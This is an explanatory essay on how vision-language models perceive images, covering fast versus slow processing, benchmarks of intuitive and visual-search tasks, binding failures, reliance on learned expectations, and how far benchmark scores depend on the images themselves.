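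In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) counts all large language models as System 2 because they write their output one token at a time. His System 1 models are smaller, specialized networks that turn an input into a decision, such as whether an email is spam, in one or a few passes. He gives their response time as 10 to 70 ms, compared with 0.5 to 5 seconds for a language model. Yu and colleagues would therefore class a vision-language model that answers "kitchen" without thinking tokens as System 1, while Roitman would class it as System 2.

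Chain of thought resembles Kahneman's multiplication example because the steps come in order and the text holds the partial results that a person would have to remember. A single pass, with its fixed amount of computation, resembles a glance. But a model does not tire, and someone talking nearby cannot make it lose count. People can also search a shelf without words, moving their attention from mug to mug. This scheme has no counterpart to that, since the model's slow mode consists of writing.

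In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that computers could already play board games as well as many adults, but no machine could match the perception of a one-year-old child. The terms System 1 and System 2, borrowed from psychology, can suggest the opposite, that a model will easily do whatever people do without effort. The question is whether Moravec's observation still holds for current models.

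### A test of inferences that people make easily

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to measure intuitive inference, which it defines as inference that is fast and automatic, rests on everyday experience, and is available even to people who cannot easily explain it. The benchmark has 522 questions, 288 about still images and 234 about silent video clips. The questions ask what happened just before the scene, what will happen next, what would fit or be within reach, what people intend, or which pattern a scene follows.

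Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and three rounds of review removed 85 per cent of them. Reviewers rejected a question if it needed special knowledge, if an enlarged crop of the picture would make the answer obvious, or if they could not all agree on the answer. Models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 marks an answer correct only if it meets every point on a human-written list.

Two of the questions appear in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). One shows a striped flag on a pole against the sky and asks which way the wind is blowing. The correct answer is towards the camera. The other shows horses pulling ploughs across a field and asks whether the chains are bearing the plough's weight. The chains are taut, which shows that they are. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 tried each question three times, and every time they answered wrongly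 that the wind was blowing from right to left across the picture and that the chains hung slack.

Twenty people answered 93.1 per cent of the questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra did best of the 25 models that Guo and colleagues tested, with 53.6 per cent, and most of the others scored below 40. Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6 per cent, so the questions can rarely be answered from their wording alone. Scale Labs, which keeps the leaderboard, has since added Gemini 4 Argon with 55.4 per cent. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra is well within the margin of error.

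The same models can do work that takes skilled people a long time. Scale Labs reports results for Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, a program that lets it run commands and use tools. It solves 99.4 per cent of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which come from real software projects. With the same program, it answered 51.3 per cent of 388 questions from Humanity's Sixth Sense.

It is less certain that people answered these questions at a glance. Guo and colleagues report neither a time limit nor answering times, and half of the video clips last longer than 76 seconds. One question asks whether two more books would fit on a library shelf, and answering it means imagining the other books pushed together, much like judging a narrow parking space. The reviewers also kept only questions on which they all agreed, so a high human score was likely from the start. On the other hand, people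 were right 85.7 per cent of the time on the 63 questions where they said they were unsure, as one would expect if they relied on impressions they could not fully justify. The benchmark shows that models fail at many questions that ordinary adults get right without training, but not that all of these are System 1 questions.

Together with the earlier finding that models tend to fail on the visual tasks that take people longest, this suggests that a model will probably have trouble with questions that take people a long time, but may also have trouble with ones that people find easy.

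### Why more thinking helps only a little

If the models only lacked time to think, more thinking should close the gap. Guo and colleagues ran three models at different effort settings. Going from the lowest setting to the highest raised the average score across all questions by about 11 points for GPT-6 Astra, 6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Scores fell in some categories. GPT-6 Astra lost 14 points on questions about past events when it moved up one setting, but that is seven questions out of fifty, each attempted once, so it may be chance.

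Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 sort 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53 per cent of them, the model had misread something visible, and in 41 per cent it had missed or misread something that the scene only implied. In the other 5 per cent, it had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion. These shares are rough, because Claude Opus 5 saw the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, but not the picture. If they are roughly right, most failures happen because the model gets the facts of the scene wrong before it reasons from them.

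With still images, models often treat things that overlap in the flat picture as if they were lined up in space. One question about a shop front is whether the letter T in the "WAL-MART" sign would land on the stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra answered that it would, because the two are vertically aligned, but the stop sign is not underneath the letter. This looks like Kahneman's substitution of an easy question for a hard one, though in the opposite direction from the corridor drawing, where people judge sizes on a flat page as if the scene had depth.

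Tools helped more than extra thinking, but the size of the gain varied widely. On the set of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8 to 51.3 per cent when it could crop and enlarge pictures and run its own code in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra rose from 54.4 to 59.3 per cent in Codex, OpenAI's counterpart. Across four such pairings of model and program, nearly all the common kinds of error became rarer. Confusion of overlap with alignment remained about as common, with 102 cases before and 101 after, because enlarging part of a flat picture does not add depth.

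In one case, tools made the answer worse. The question was where a light bulb hanging above a bald man would land, relative to his body, if it fell. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered on all three attempts that it would land behind him. With tools, it enlarged the bulb and the man's head, measured rows of pixels and drew a vertical line down the picture from the bulb. The line passed through his head, so the model answered that the bulb would land there. It had noted that a bulb hanging half a metre behind the man would miss him, and then dismissed the possibility. The answer depended on how far back the bulb was hanging, but the model spent 36 steps measuring the flat picture.

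## What a model gets from one pass over an image

Most wrong answers on Humanity's Sixth Sense seem to have started with the model getting the facts of the scene wrong, before it reasoned about them. A model gets those facts from the image tokens, so its answers depend heavily on what it can extract from them in a single pass. One pass is usually enough for recognition, but models do much worse when a picture contains many similar objects and the question is about one of them or how many there are.

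### From patches to an answer

To identify the room in the kitchen photograph, the vision encoder starts with one list of numbers per patch, which records little more than the colours and edges inside that patch. It then passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer updates every list with some of the content of the others, in proportions that the network calculates from the lists themselves. The list for a patch that shows only a dark curve can come to represent the rim of a mug, because the patches next to it show the rest of the mug. The network updates all the lists at once, so a crowded shelf takes no more steps than a bare one.

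One pass works well for recognizing a kitchen because the evidence is spread all over the picture. The kettle, the plates and the mugs each make "kitchen" a little more likely, and the network can add these contributions in any order. It could still get the right answer with many patches in shadow. Finding a red mug with a white handle is harder because the evidence is in just a few patches, and other mugs, such as another red one, make it harder to find.

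AI researchers call the exchange between patches "attention", which can mislead anyone who knows the word from psychology. People direct their attention to one place at a time, usually because they are looking for something. In a vision encoder, all the patches exchange content with each other. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-Like Attention?* that the effect is often closer to grouping patches that look alike than to choosing where to look. The encoder also usually doesn't receive the question, so it produces the same tokens whether the user asks about the room or about a handle.

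Fine detail suffers at the first step because small things in the same patch share a token. Zhang and colleagues see this as consistent with earlier findings that models have trouble with small objects.

### Recognizing things by their outline

One limit of recognition concerns outlines. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a comparison of people with more than 200 image-recognition networks in the journal *iScience*. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes how they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur, without any outline. In a third kind, many small objects side by side filled the whole picture, which preserved the inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

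The networks did worse than people when the silhouette was the only clue, and none reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. They also made some mistakes that no person would make. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they labeled cats "crossword puzzle".

A single patch of an image can show a cat's fur, but the cat's outline exists only in the arrangement of many patches. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests whether models use that arrangement, with pairs of images made of the same local pieces arranged to show different objects. A viewer who relies on the pieces alone can get at most one image in each pair right. The researchers tried 86 vision models and concluded that such models rely mainly on local texture, whereas people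 use both texture and arrangement.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) notes that people get shape not only from an object's outline but also from inner edges, shading and shadows, which a silhouette leaves out. A network that cannot name a cat from its silhouette may still make some use of shape in an ordinary photograph.

Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, presents the *iScience* result as a structural problem that more data or larger networks will not fix. Testing existing networks, even 200 of them, can't establish that, because a different kind of training might remove the weakness. The result applies most directly to image-recognition networks. The vision encoder in a vision-language model belongs to the same broad family, so the model probably inherits some of the weakness, but not necessarily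 all of it.

### Which property belongs to which object

To find the red mug with the white handle, a model has to keep track of which handle belongs to which mug. This is the binding problem. Suppose one shelf holds a red mug with a white handle and a green mug with a red handle, while another holds a red mug with a red handle and a green mug with a white handle. Only the first shelf has the mug in question, but both contain one red mug, one green mug, one white handle and one red handle, so a description that merely adds up the properties is the same for both.

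The number of shelves that fit the same description grows quickly with the number of mugs. Four mugs of different colours can be paired with four handles of different colours in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Eight mugs and eight handles can be paired in 40,320 ways.

Each image token in a vision model belongs to a particular place in the picture, so a token from the edge of a mug can record that red meets white there. But to answer a question about the picture, the language part of the model has to combine content from many tokens into a list of numbers, and that list has the same length however many mugs it describes. When the list describes several mugs, the model can wrongly pair the red of one with the white handle of another.

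Declan Campbell and colleagues argued in *Understanding the limits of vision language models through the lens of the binding problem* (2024) that the binding problem explains why models that describe complicated photographs well can fail at counting and at simple searches. A system that uses the same resources to represent several objects has to process them one at a time to keep them apart, which a single pass does not allow. Campbell and colleagues found that the models got worse at conjunction search as the number of objects increased. People make similar mistakes when they have to answer quickly, such as wrongly combining features in Treisman's early experiment with drawings of faces.

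### Looking for a yellow square

Zhang and colleagues tested people and models on identical pictures, whereas Campbell and colleagues did not test people on their searches. The question was always whether the picture contained a plain yellow square or, in three-dimensional scenes, a plain yellow cube. Half of the pictures contained the target. The researchers varied the other items in nine ways and showed 4 to 256 items per picture. They made 25 versions of each arrangement, for a total of 6,300 pictures.

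The researchers recruited 1,250 people online, each of whom judged 126 pictures. They also tested three small Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B, which were told to output 1 if the target was there and 0 if it wasn't. They report switching off thinking only for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each model judged each picture ten times. To get some variation in the answers, the researchers added between one and ten dots to the instructions, because even meaningless changes like this can alter a language model's answer.

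When the target was the only yellow item, the models made errors less than 5 per cent of the time at every set size, with little difference between three blue shapes and 255. People also took about the same time however many blue shapes there were. The models were also good at finding a yellow square among yellow circles, although in the three-dimensional scenes they made somewhat more errors as the number of items grew.

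In the conjunction searches, the other items included yellow circles and blue squares, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify the target, and the models' errors rose with the number of items. When the researchers mixed in a third kind of item, the models were wrong 40 to 50 per cent of the time when there were many items, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

In the easier searches, the models could tell yellow from blue and squares from circles when only one of these distinctions mattered, and the shapes were the same size in every search. Loss of detail is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they failed when they had to use both color and shape. Trouble binding the two together explains the failures better. Loss of detail probably did matter in another of the nine searches, where the models had to find a plain yellow square among yellow squares with a speckled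 texture on a sixth of their surface. With 256 items, they missed the plain square about half the time.

The searches that were hard for people were largely also hard for the models. Zhang and colleagues ranked the nine kinds of search, each in its flat and its three-dimensional form, by how long people took and by how often the models were wrong. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation between people's errors and the models' errors was 0.82. These correlations don't show that the models search as people do, because some displays may be hard for any system. The researchers concluded that the underlying computations differ significantly.

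Adding blue circles to a mixture of yellow circles and blue squares made the search easier for people and harder for the models. People can ignore everything blue and check only the yellow items. A display of 128 items had 65 yellow items without the blue circles and 43 with them. In a single pass, the models can't discard the blue items first and then go back to the rest.

### Lopsided answers

Models and people also made different mistakes about whether the target was present. In the search among yellow circles and blue squares, the models missed the target at most 9 per cent of the time, but at the largest set size they reported a yellow square in more than half of the pictures that had none. They leaned towards "present" again when the researchers added blue circles. In three-dimensional scenes with textured yellow cubes among the other items, they leaned towards "absent". They were almost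 always right when the target was absent, but missed it in up to 79 per cent of the pictures that contained it.

In all but the easiest searches, people took longer when there was no target. They were more accurate on pictures without a target than on pictures with one, and their typical mistake was stopping too early and missing the target. Unlike a person who isn't sure, a model limited to a single pass can't keep looking. When that pass doesn't settle the question, the models appear to fall back on a standard answer. That answer changes with the kind of picture, so a user couldn't correct for it with a simple rule such as distrusting every "no".

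The models' errors hardly depended on where the target was in the picture, while people did best near the centre. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that the lopsided answers arise when the model selects a response, not because it sees some parts of the picture poorly. Letting a model think first may not fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues mention that in 2026 Wick reported a similar reversal in reasoning models, using thinking tokens to measure effort.

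### Other models, and some extra practice

All three of these models came from one company. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.2 90B, from three other companies. The models had to identify which quarter of the picture contained the target, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. In one experiment, the pictures contained the digits 2 and 5, rotated at random angles.

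GPT-4o found a digit of a different colour from the rest 85 per cent of the time, and it did as well with 99 other digits as with a few. When all the digits were the same colour and it had to find a single 2 among 5s, or a single 5 among 2s, its accuracy fell as the number of digits rose. It also fell when only a combination of colour and shape identified the target. Even when the target differed in colour, the easiest kind of search, Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it only 68 per cent of the time and Llama 55 per cent.

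Burden and colleagues then trained GPT-4o further on the search among digits of one colour, using pictures with at most 49 other digits. Ten examples helped a little, and a hundred or a thousand helped a lot. The improvement carried over to pictures with 50 to 99 other digits, which the training had not included, so lack of practice explains some of the weakness. But this search never became as easy as finding a digit by its colour, much as Treisman and Gelade's most practised viewers still took longer with each additional letter on the card.

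GPT-4o also showed a bias similar to people's expectation that light comes from above. When asked to find the one shaded ball lit from the opposite direction to the others, it located 73 per cent of the balls lit from below and 55 per cent of those lit from above, and it did worse when the light came from the side. People showed the same pattern, because a ball lit from below stands out to someone used to light from above. GPT-4o seems to have picked up this bias in training.

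### Geometry, counting and mental rotation

Other simple tasks cause trouble too. *Vision language models are blind* (Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, 2024), now mainly of historical interest, reported that the models of the time did little better than chance at telling whether two circles overlapped or which letter had a ring around it. People rarely get such questions wrong. The models did well when the shapes stood clearly apart. The researchers found that the vision encoders' output contained enough information for the right answers, but the language part did not use it effectively.

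*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, by Nicholas Budny, Kia Ghods and colleagues, proposes that such failures have a common cause: models lack serial processing, the ability to work through an image step by step. Campbell is a co-author, so the paper is not fully independent of the work on binding. The researchers used people's response times to measure how many steps a task takes, and predicted that models would be least accurate where people are slowest. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5 VL.

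The geometry task showed six figures together. Five followed the same rule, such as two lines being parallel or a line just touching a circle, and the goal was to pick the one that broke it. The researchers rated the complexity of each of the 37 rules from one to four by how many basic elements it needed. On more complex rules, people took longer and the models made more mistakes. The correlation between people's times and the models' accuracy across the rules was −0.73, where −1 would mean that one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises.

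In the counting task, people and models counted one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either separate or overlapping by 60 to 80 per cent, and either all one colour or each a different colour. When separate shapes were all one colour, people were right 98.7 per cent of the time and the models 85.0 per cent. When those shapes overlapped, accuracy fell to 69.9 per cent for people and 43.9 per cent for the models. Giving the overlapping shapes different colours raised the models' accuracy to 61.7 per cent but hardly changed people's.

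The third task followed Shepard and Metzler's mental rotation experiment but used letter-like shapes instead of cube figures. The models became less accurate as the angle between the two shapes increased, and much less accurate beyond 75 degrees. Over angles up to 90 degrees, the correlation between the models' accuracy and people's response times was −0.88. But the models averaged only 56.7 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while people averaged 79.6 per cent.

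The correlations fit the hypothesis but can't prove it, because people may be slow on a picture for a reason unrelated to steps. For example, shapes that hide most of one another are hard to make out, and people got about three in ten of those pictures wrong even with unlimited time. Giving the models extra steps on the same pictures provides better evidence.

### Adding written reasoning and tools

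Budny and colleagues tried three kinds of extra steps. They asked the same four models to write out a chain of thought before answering. They tested newer models trained to reason: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They also let o3 use tools in ChatGPT to crop and rotate images.

The tool tests covered 400 difficult trials: 100 on the more complex geometry rules, 100 on rotations of 90 degrees or more, and 200 on counting eight shapes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these trials.

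| Task | People | Models, no added steps | Chain of thought | Reasoning models | o3 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd figure out | 58.0 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 49.3 | 66.0 |
| Eight separate shapes, one colour | 96.9 | 58.5 | 70.9 | 79.2 | 100 |
| Eight separate shapes, different colours | 93.8 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Eight overlapping shapes, one colour | 73.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
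| Eight overlapping shapes, different colours | 73.9 | 14.5 | 18.1 | 29.3 | 28.0 |
| Mental rotation | 75.2 | 47.8 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 88.8 |

Written reasoning helped most when the shapes were separate and had different colours. Budny and colleagues explain that a model can then name each shape by its colour and tick it off. It has no such names for eight overlapping grey shapes or for the stages of rotating a letter by 120 degrees. This explanation is probably incomplete, because different colours also helped the models with overlapping shapes when they weren't asked to work step by step. Colour may also make it easier to tell where one shape ends and the next begins.

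Tools helped much more with rotation. A program can turn an image by an exact angle, so the model then only has to see whether two upright shapes match, which is close to recognition. Cropping lets the model look at separate shapes one by one, but overlapping shapes still overlap in the crop. With tools, o3 counted the single-coloured heap correctly 10 per cent of the time, about what it would have scored by picking a number from one to eight at random. On the kitchen shelf, these tools should help with mugs that stand side by side but do little for mugs crowded behind one another.

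In Budny and colleagues' figures, reasoning models did better than the original models on overlapping shapes of different colours, although the paper reports no significant gain from reasoning on overlapping shapes. On the full set of pictures, with one to eight shapes, the original models scored 61.7 per cent on these shapes and the reasoning models 72.1 per cent, about the human level of 71.8. Both groups of models scored 43.9 per cent on overlapping shapes of one colour.

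Another weakness of comparing the original models with the reasoning models is that some of the gain may come from the newer models being better in general. The chain-of-thought test avoids this because it used the same four models, and its gains were small. On the full set, accuracy rose from 85.0 to 89.2 per cent for separate shapes of one colour and from 91.3 to 96.0 per cent for separate shapes of different colours, and it hardly changed for rotation. The tool tests used a single model and only 50 trials for each kind of counting picture. The rise from about half right to 88.8 per cent on rotation is too large to be chance, but differences of about ten points in the table could be.

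### How current models compare

The models in all these search, counting and rotation experiments are old or small. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments in August 2025, Burden and colleagues used models from 2024, and the newest models Budny and colleagues tested were o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a leading model of late 2026 would overlook a yellow square or miscount eight separate shapes.

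For models released in 2026, the closest evidence comes from the two harder tests described earlier, *An Exam for Active Observers* and Humanity's Sixth Sense. Neither varies the number of similar objects while keeping everything else the same, so neither can show whether binding is still the cause when a current model fails. But the gap between models and people on detailed visual questions has persisted since the models of 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.5 did far worse than people on the first test, and GPT-6 Astra did far worse than people on the second.

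## Quick answers that come from expectation

A model that answers quickly can mix up which handle belongs to which mug. It can also report what pictures of this kind usually show instead of what is in this one. The kitchen photograph has no drinking glass, but shelves full of mugs and plates often hold one, so a model asked whether there is a glass may answer "yes". AI researchers call this kind of expectation a prior.

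### How the picture competes with the expectation

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, collected pictures that contradict what a model would expect, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They used only pictures for which the model gave the expected answer when it had no image. They compared how strongly the model favoured "eagle" and "parrot" when it saw the picture. On their main set of pictures, the eleven open models favoured the answer shown in the picture between 64 and 82 per cent of the time and the expected answer otherwise.

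Two things affected which answer the model gave: how clear the picture was, and how strongly the model favoured the expected answer without the picture. Each multiplied the odds by its own factor, with no sign that one changed the effect of the other. As an invented example, suppose the question and the general look of the shelf make "glass" nine times as likely as "no glass". If a blurred photograph favours "no glass" by three to one, "glass" is still three times as likely. If a sharp photograph favours "no glass" by ninety to one, "no glass" becomes ten times as likely. The expectation is the same in both cases, but it decides the answer only when the picture is poor. In the experiments, the two factors explained only 3 to 10 per cent of the variation between individual cases, so they can't predict any one answer.

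The object that broke the expectation was the most important part of the picture. Turning the eagle grey made "eagle" less likely, while turning an equally large area elsewhere grey changed almost nothing. When the researchers blurred the whole picture and then restored only the object, the share of answers that followed the picture rose by 10 to 35 points. Sharpening the object in a picture that was already clear did not help. Clearer pictures also had more influence on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

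The expectation also comes from the rest of the picture. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five leading models of early 2025 on pictures of familiar things such as animals, logos, flags and chessboards. The models answered every question about the ordinary versions correctly. On slightly altered versions, such as a bird with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, their average accuracy across the whole test was 17 per cent, and about three quarters of their answers were the ones that fit the familiar version. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that the surroundings prompted the familiar answer. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

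Training does little to discourage models from relying on expectation. They are trained to give the right answer to a question about an image. If the question alone is usually enough to guess the answer, a model that ignores the image does almost as well as one that uses it, as *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues. More data of the same kind would not widen the gap between them.

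### Textbook answers to altered illusions

Optical illusions are a good test because the textbook answers are well known. A model can correctly say that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal just by recognizing the illusion, without comparing them. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built VI-Probe, a test based on 27 classic illusions. They altered each illusion in ten steps of increasing strength so that the right answer was reversed, for example by making one line actually longer. They also made control versions of the original and altered pictures without the misleading parts, such as the fins.

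They asked about each picture twice, once whether the two things were the same and once whether they were different, and counted a model as accurate only if both answers were right. They also measured consistency, the share of pairs in which the two answers were opposites. GPT-5 was consistent in 92 per cent of pairs but right in only 61 per cent, so in almost a third of pairs its answers were consistent but both wrong. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave the same answer to both questions in 47 per cent of pairs, such as "no, they are not the same" and "no, they are not different".

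The last measure, the illusion multiplier R, is the drop in accuracy from the classic illusions to the altered ones, divided by the drop on the controls. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.7 to 4.5 per cent on the illusions, a drop of 87.3 points, and from 96.6 to 52.2 per cent on the controls, a drop of 44.3 points, so its R is 87.3 ÷ 44.3 = 1.97. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the fifteen models.

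| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Control, original | Control, altered | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9 | 15.6 | 89.3 | 24.2 | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |
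| GPT-5 Nano | 46.2 | 47.4 | 55.9 | 66.1 | 0.12 |

Sun and colleagues take an R well above 1, as with GPT-5, to mean that a remembered answer overrides the picture. They interpret an R of about 1, as with Claude Opus 4.1, as a sign that memory and vision compete. They attribute the lower values of the Qwen models to weak vision, since these models also do badly on altered pictures with no illusion in them.

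The evidence that GPT-5 answers from expectation is strong. Its accuracy on the altered illusions stayed between 0 and 5 per cent at all ten strengths, far below chance, while its accuracy on the controls ranged from about 25 to 70 per cent. The labels for the other model families are less certain. Qwen3-VL-32B and Claude Opus 4.1 have almost the same R but are in different categories. A model that does badly on the classic illusion will have a low R whatever the cause, because it has little accuracy left to lose. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano are from the same company but at opposite ends of the table, so size may matter as much as family.

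Telling the models to ignore what they knew and compare carefully did not solve the problem. On illusions of size, this instruction raised GPT-5's accuracy on the altered pictures by 64 points but lowered it on the classic ones by 84. It seems more likely that the instruction changed the model's standard answer from "the same" to "different" than that it switched the model from recall to visual analysis, as Sun and colleagues conclude. A model that was really comparing sizes should do well on both kinds of picture.

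### The right place, the wrong answer

In some of these errors, the relevant detail reached the part of the model that answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used questions for which people had marked the region of the picture that contains the answer, often a few words on a label or in a document. They measured how much attention each layer of a model gave to each image token. The early layers attended mostly to the question, while the deeper layers concentrated on small regions of the picture and gave the marked region much more attention than the rest, even when the final answer was wrong. In one example, a model attended to the right place on a Logitech product but named a "nano receiver", a term that was not in the picture, probably because "Logitech" and "nano receiver" often occur together in text.

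The researchers then used this attention to help the models, by darkening the parts of the picture that the deep layers had largely ignored and asking the question again. Averaged over four sets of questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose for all eight models tested, with a mean gain of 5.7 percentage points. Simply telling the models to look at the evidence changed the score by less than a point.

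That gain is modest, equal to between a tenth and a fifth of each model's wrong answers. For technical reasons, the researchers used attention from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, for four of the eight models, so those four models' gains don't show that they had found the right place themselves. Attention to a region doesn't prove that a model has read it correctly.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) looked for the correct answer inside the network. The researchers used pairs of pictures like Vo and colleagues' altered animals, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the altered ones. The researchers then trained small extra networks, called probes, to read a count from the model's internal numbers at each layer.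 In about half of the cases where this model gave the familiar wrong count, a probe at a middle layer gave the correct count a probability above 50 per cent. For a larger version of the model, this happened in 62 per cent of cases. In later layers the familiar count replaced the correct one.

So the third leg was often represented in the network but had too little influence on the answer. But a probe may pick up information that the model has no way of using, so this does not mean the model "knew" the answer. Vankadaru and DuTell found that evidence from the contradicting object does not reach the point where the answer forms until the second half of the network, and that it takes much the same route as when picture and expectation agree. On this account, answers from expectation arise on the path the model ordinarily uses to read pictures, rather than from a separate malfunction.

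An earlier study, *Forgotten Polygons* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2025), attributed such errors to System 1 thinking. The researchers showed models 2,000 pictures of regular shapes with three to eight sides. When asked in words alone, the models knew that a heptagon has seven sides. GPT-4o named heptagons correctly 92 per cent of the time but counted their sides correctly only 58 per cent. The researchers concluded that the models relied on memorized associations instead of counting. When they gave GPT-4o irregular shapes marked with letters or numbers and told it to use the marks, its accuracy at counting sides rose from 7 to 93 per cent.

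The study is now mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and later work has separated causes that it grouped together. Its own data pointed to a second cause, poor vision. In one open model's vision encoder, only 41 per cent of the pictures most similar to a heptagon were heptagons, and most of the others were hexagons or octagons. Errors of this kind would occur even in a model that tried to count. Marks on the figure may also have helped by letting the model read a list instead of counting.

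### What benchmark scores show

Developers often present scores on standard sets of questions, called benchmarks, as evidence that their models understand pictures. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six benchmarks, three of them medical, but left out the images without mentioning it. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of the scores they got with the images.

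Part of that is luck. MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions, offers four answers to each of its 1,730 questions, so blind guessing would get about 430 right, or 25 per cent. GPT-5.1 got 829 right without the pictures, or 48 per cent, and 76 per cent with them. The wording of the questions and the usual facts of the subject therefore helped it score well above chance, and the pictures added 28 percentage points.

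Asadi and colleagues got a more extreme result by training a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading models, which were given the X-rays, and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It did this by learning which answers tend to go with which questions.

Researchers commonly look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling the model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This method probably finds too few of them, because GPT-5.1, given no image, did worse under that instruction than when it answered as if the image were there. Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the image. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope pictures, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and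 GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent.

That second number is easy to misread because the method also throws out many good questions. If three models guessed at random among five possible answers, at least one of them would be right on 49 per cent of the questions. Every model got the remaining questions wrong without the image, so a model that still relies on its expectation will score below the 20 per cent that chance would give. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning, and they do not claim that models never use images.

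Benchmarks vary widely in how much they depend on the images. Across the ten subject areas in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points. On a benchmark described in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1 and 9 per cent without the images. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the score without images.

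Even a benchmark that models can't answer without pictures may need only a rough look. POPE tests whether models can tell if a certain object is in a photograph. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that seven open models scored between 50 and 57 per cent without the photograph, close to guessing. But when the researchers deleted a random 75 per cent of the image tokens, accuracy fell by only about 3 per cent in two of the models.

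When 75 per cent of the image tokens are deleted at random, an object that covers 20 patches would lose all its tokens only about 0.3 per cent of the time (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times), compared with 56 per cent for one that covers two patches. The remaining tokens also carry some of the deleted content, because the vision encoder has already mixed content between patches. When the researchers blacked out 75 per cent of the photograph itself, before encoding, accuracy fell further, from between 94 and 98 per cent to between 76 and 81. The models clearly use the photographs on this test, but a high score doesn't show that they use the details.

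### Changing the detail that matters

A user can test a single answer the same way, by changing the detail that should decide it. Suppose a model correctly answers that the mug at the left end of the shelf has a white handle. The user can paint the handle blue in a photo editor and ask the same question again. If the model still answers "white", its first answer did not depend on the handle.

Lan and colleagues did this on a larger scale by replacing the object in the question with an unrelated one, so the correct answer was always "no". The six models they tested still answered "yes" between 27 and 63 per cent of the time.

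Asking about the altered picture works best in a new conversation, because models tend to stick to statements already in their text, as Lyu, Shi and Wang found. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that putting both pictures in one message can make the change more noticeable but doesn't reliably stop models from giving the expected answer. The edit also has to be large enough to remain visible after the software shrinks the picture.

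It helps to make a second edit of about the same size somewhere irrelevant, such as on a plate, which should not change the answer. If both edits change the answer, the model may be unstable. For a yes-or-no question, a single change of answer could also be luck, so it helps to try several edits.

Asking the question without the picture shows what the model expects. Vankadaru and DuTell suggest doing this in advance to find the questions on which a model is most likely to overlook the image. If the answer is the same with and without the picture, the user can't yet tell whether the picture made a difference, and changing the detail is most useful then.

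### When the expected answer is the better one

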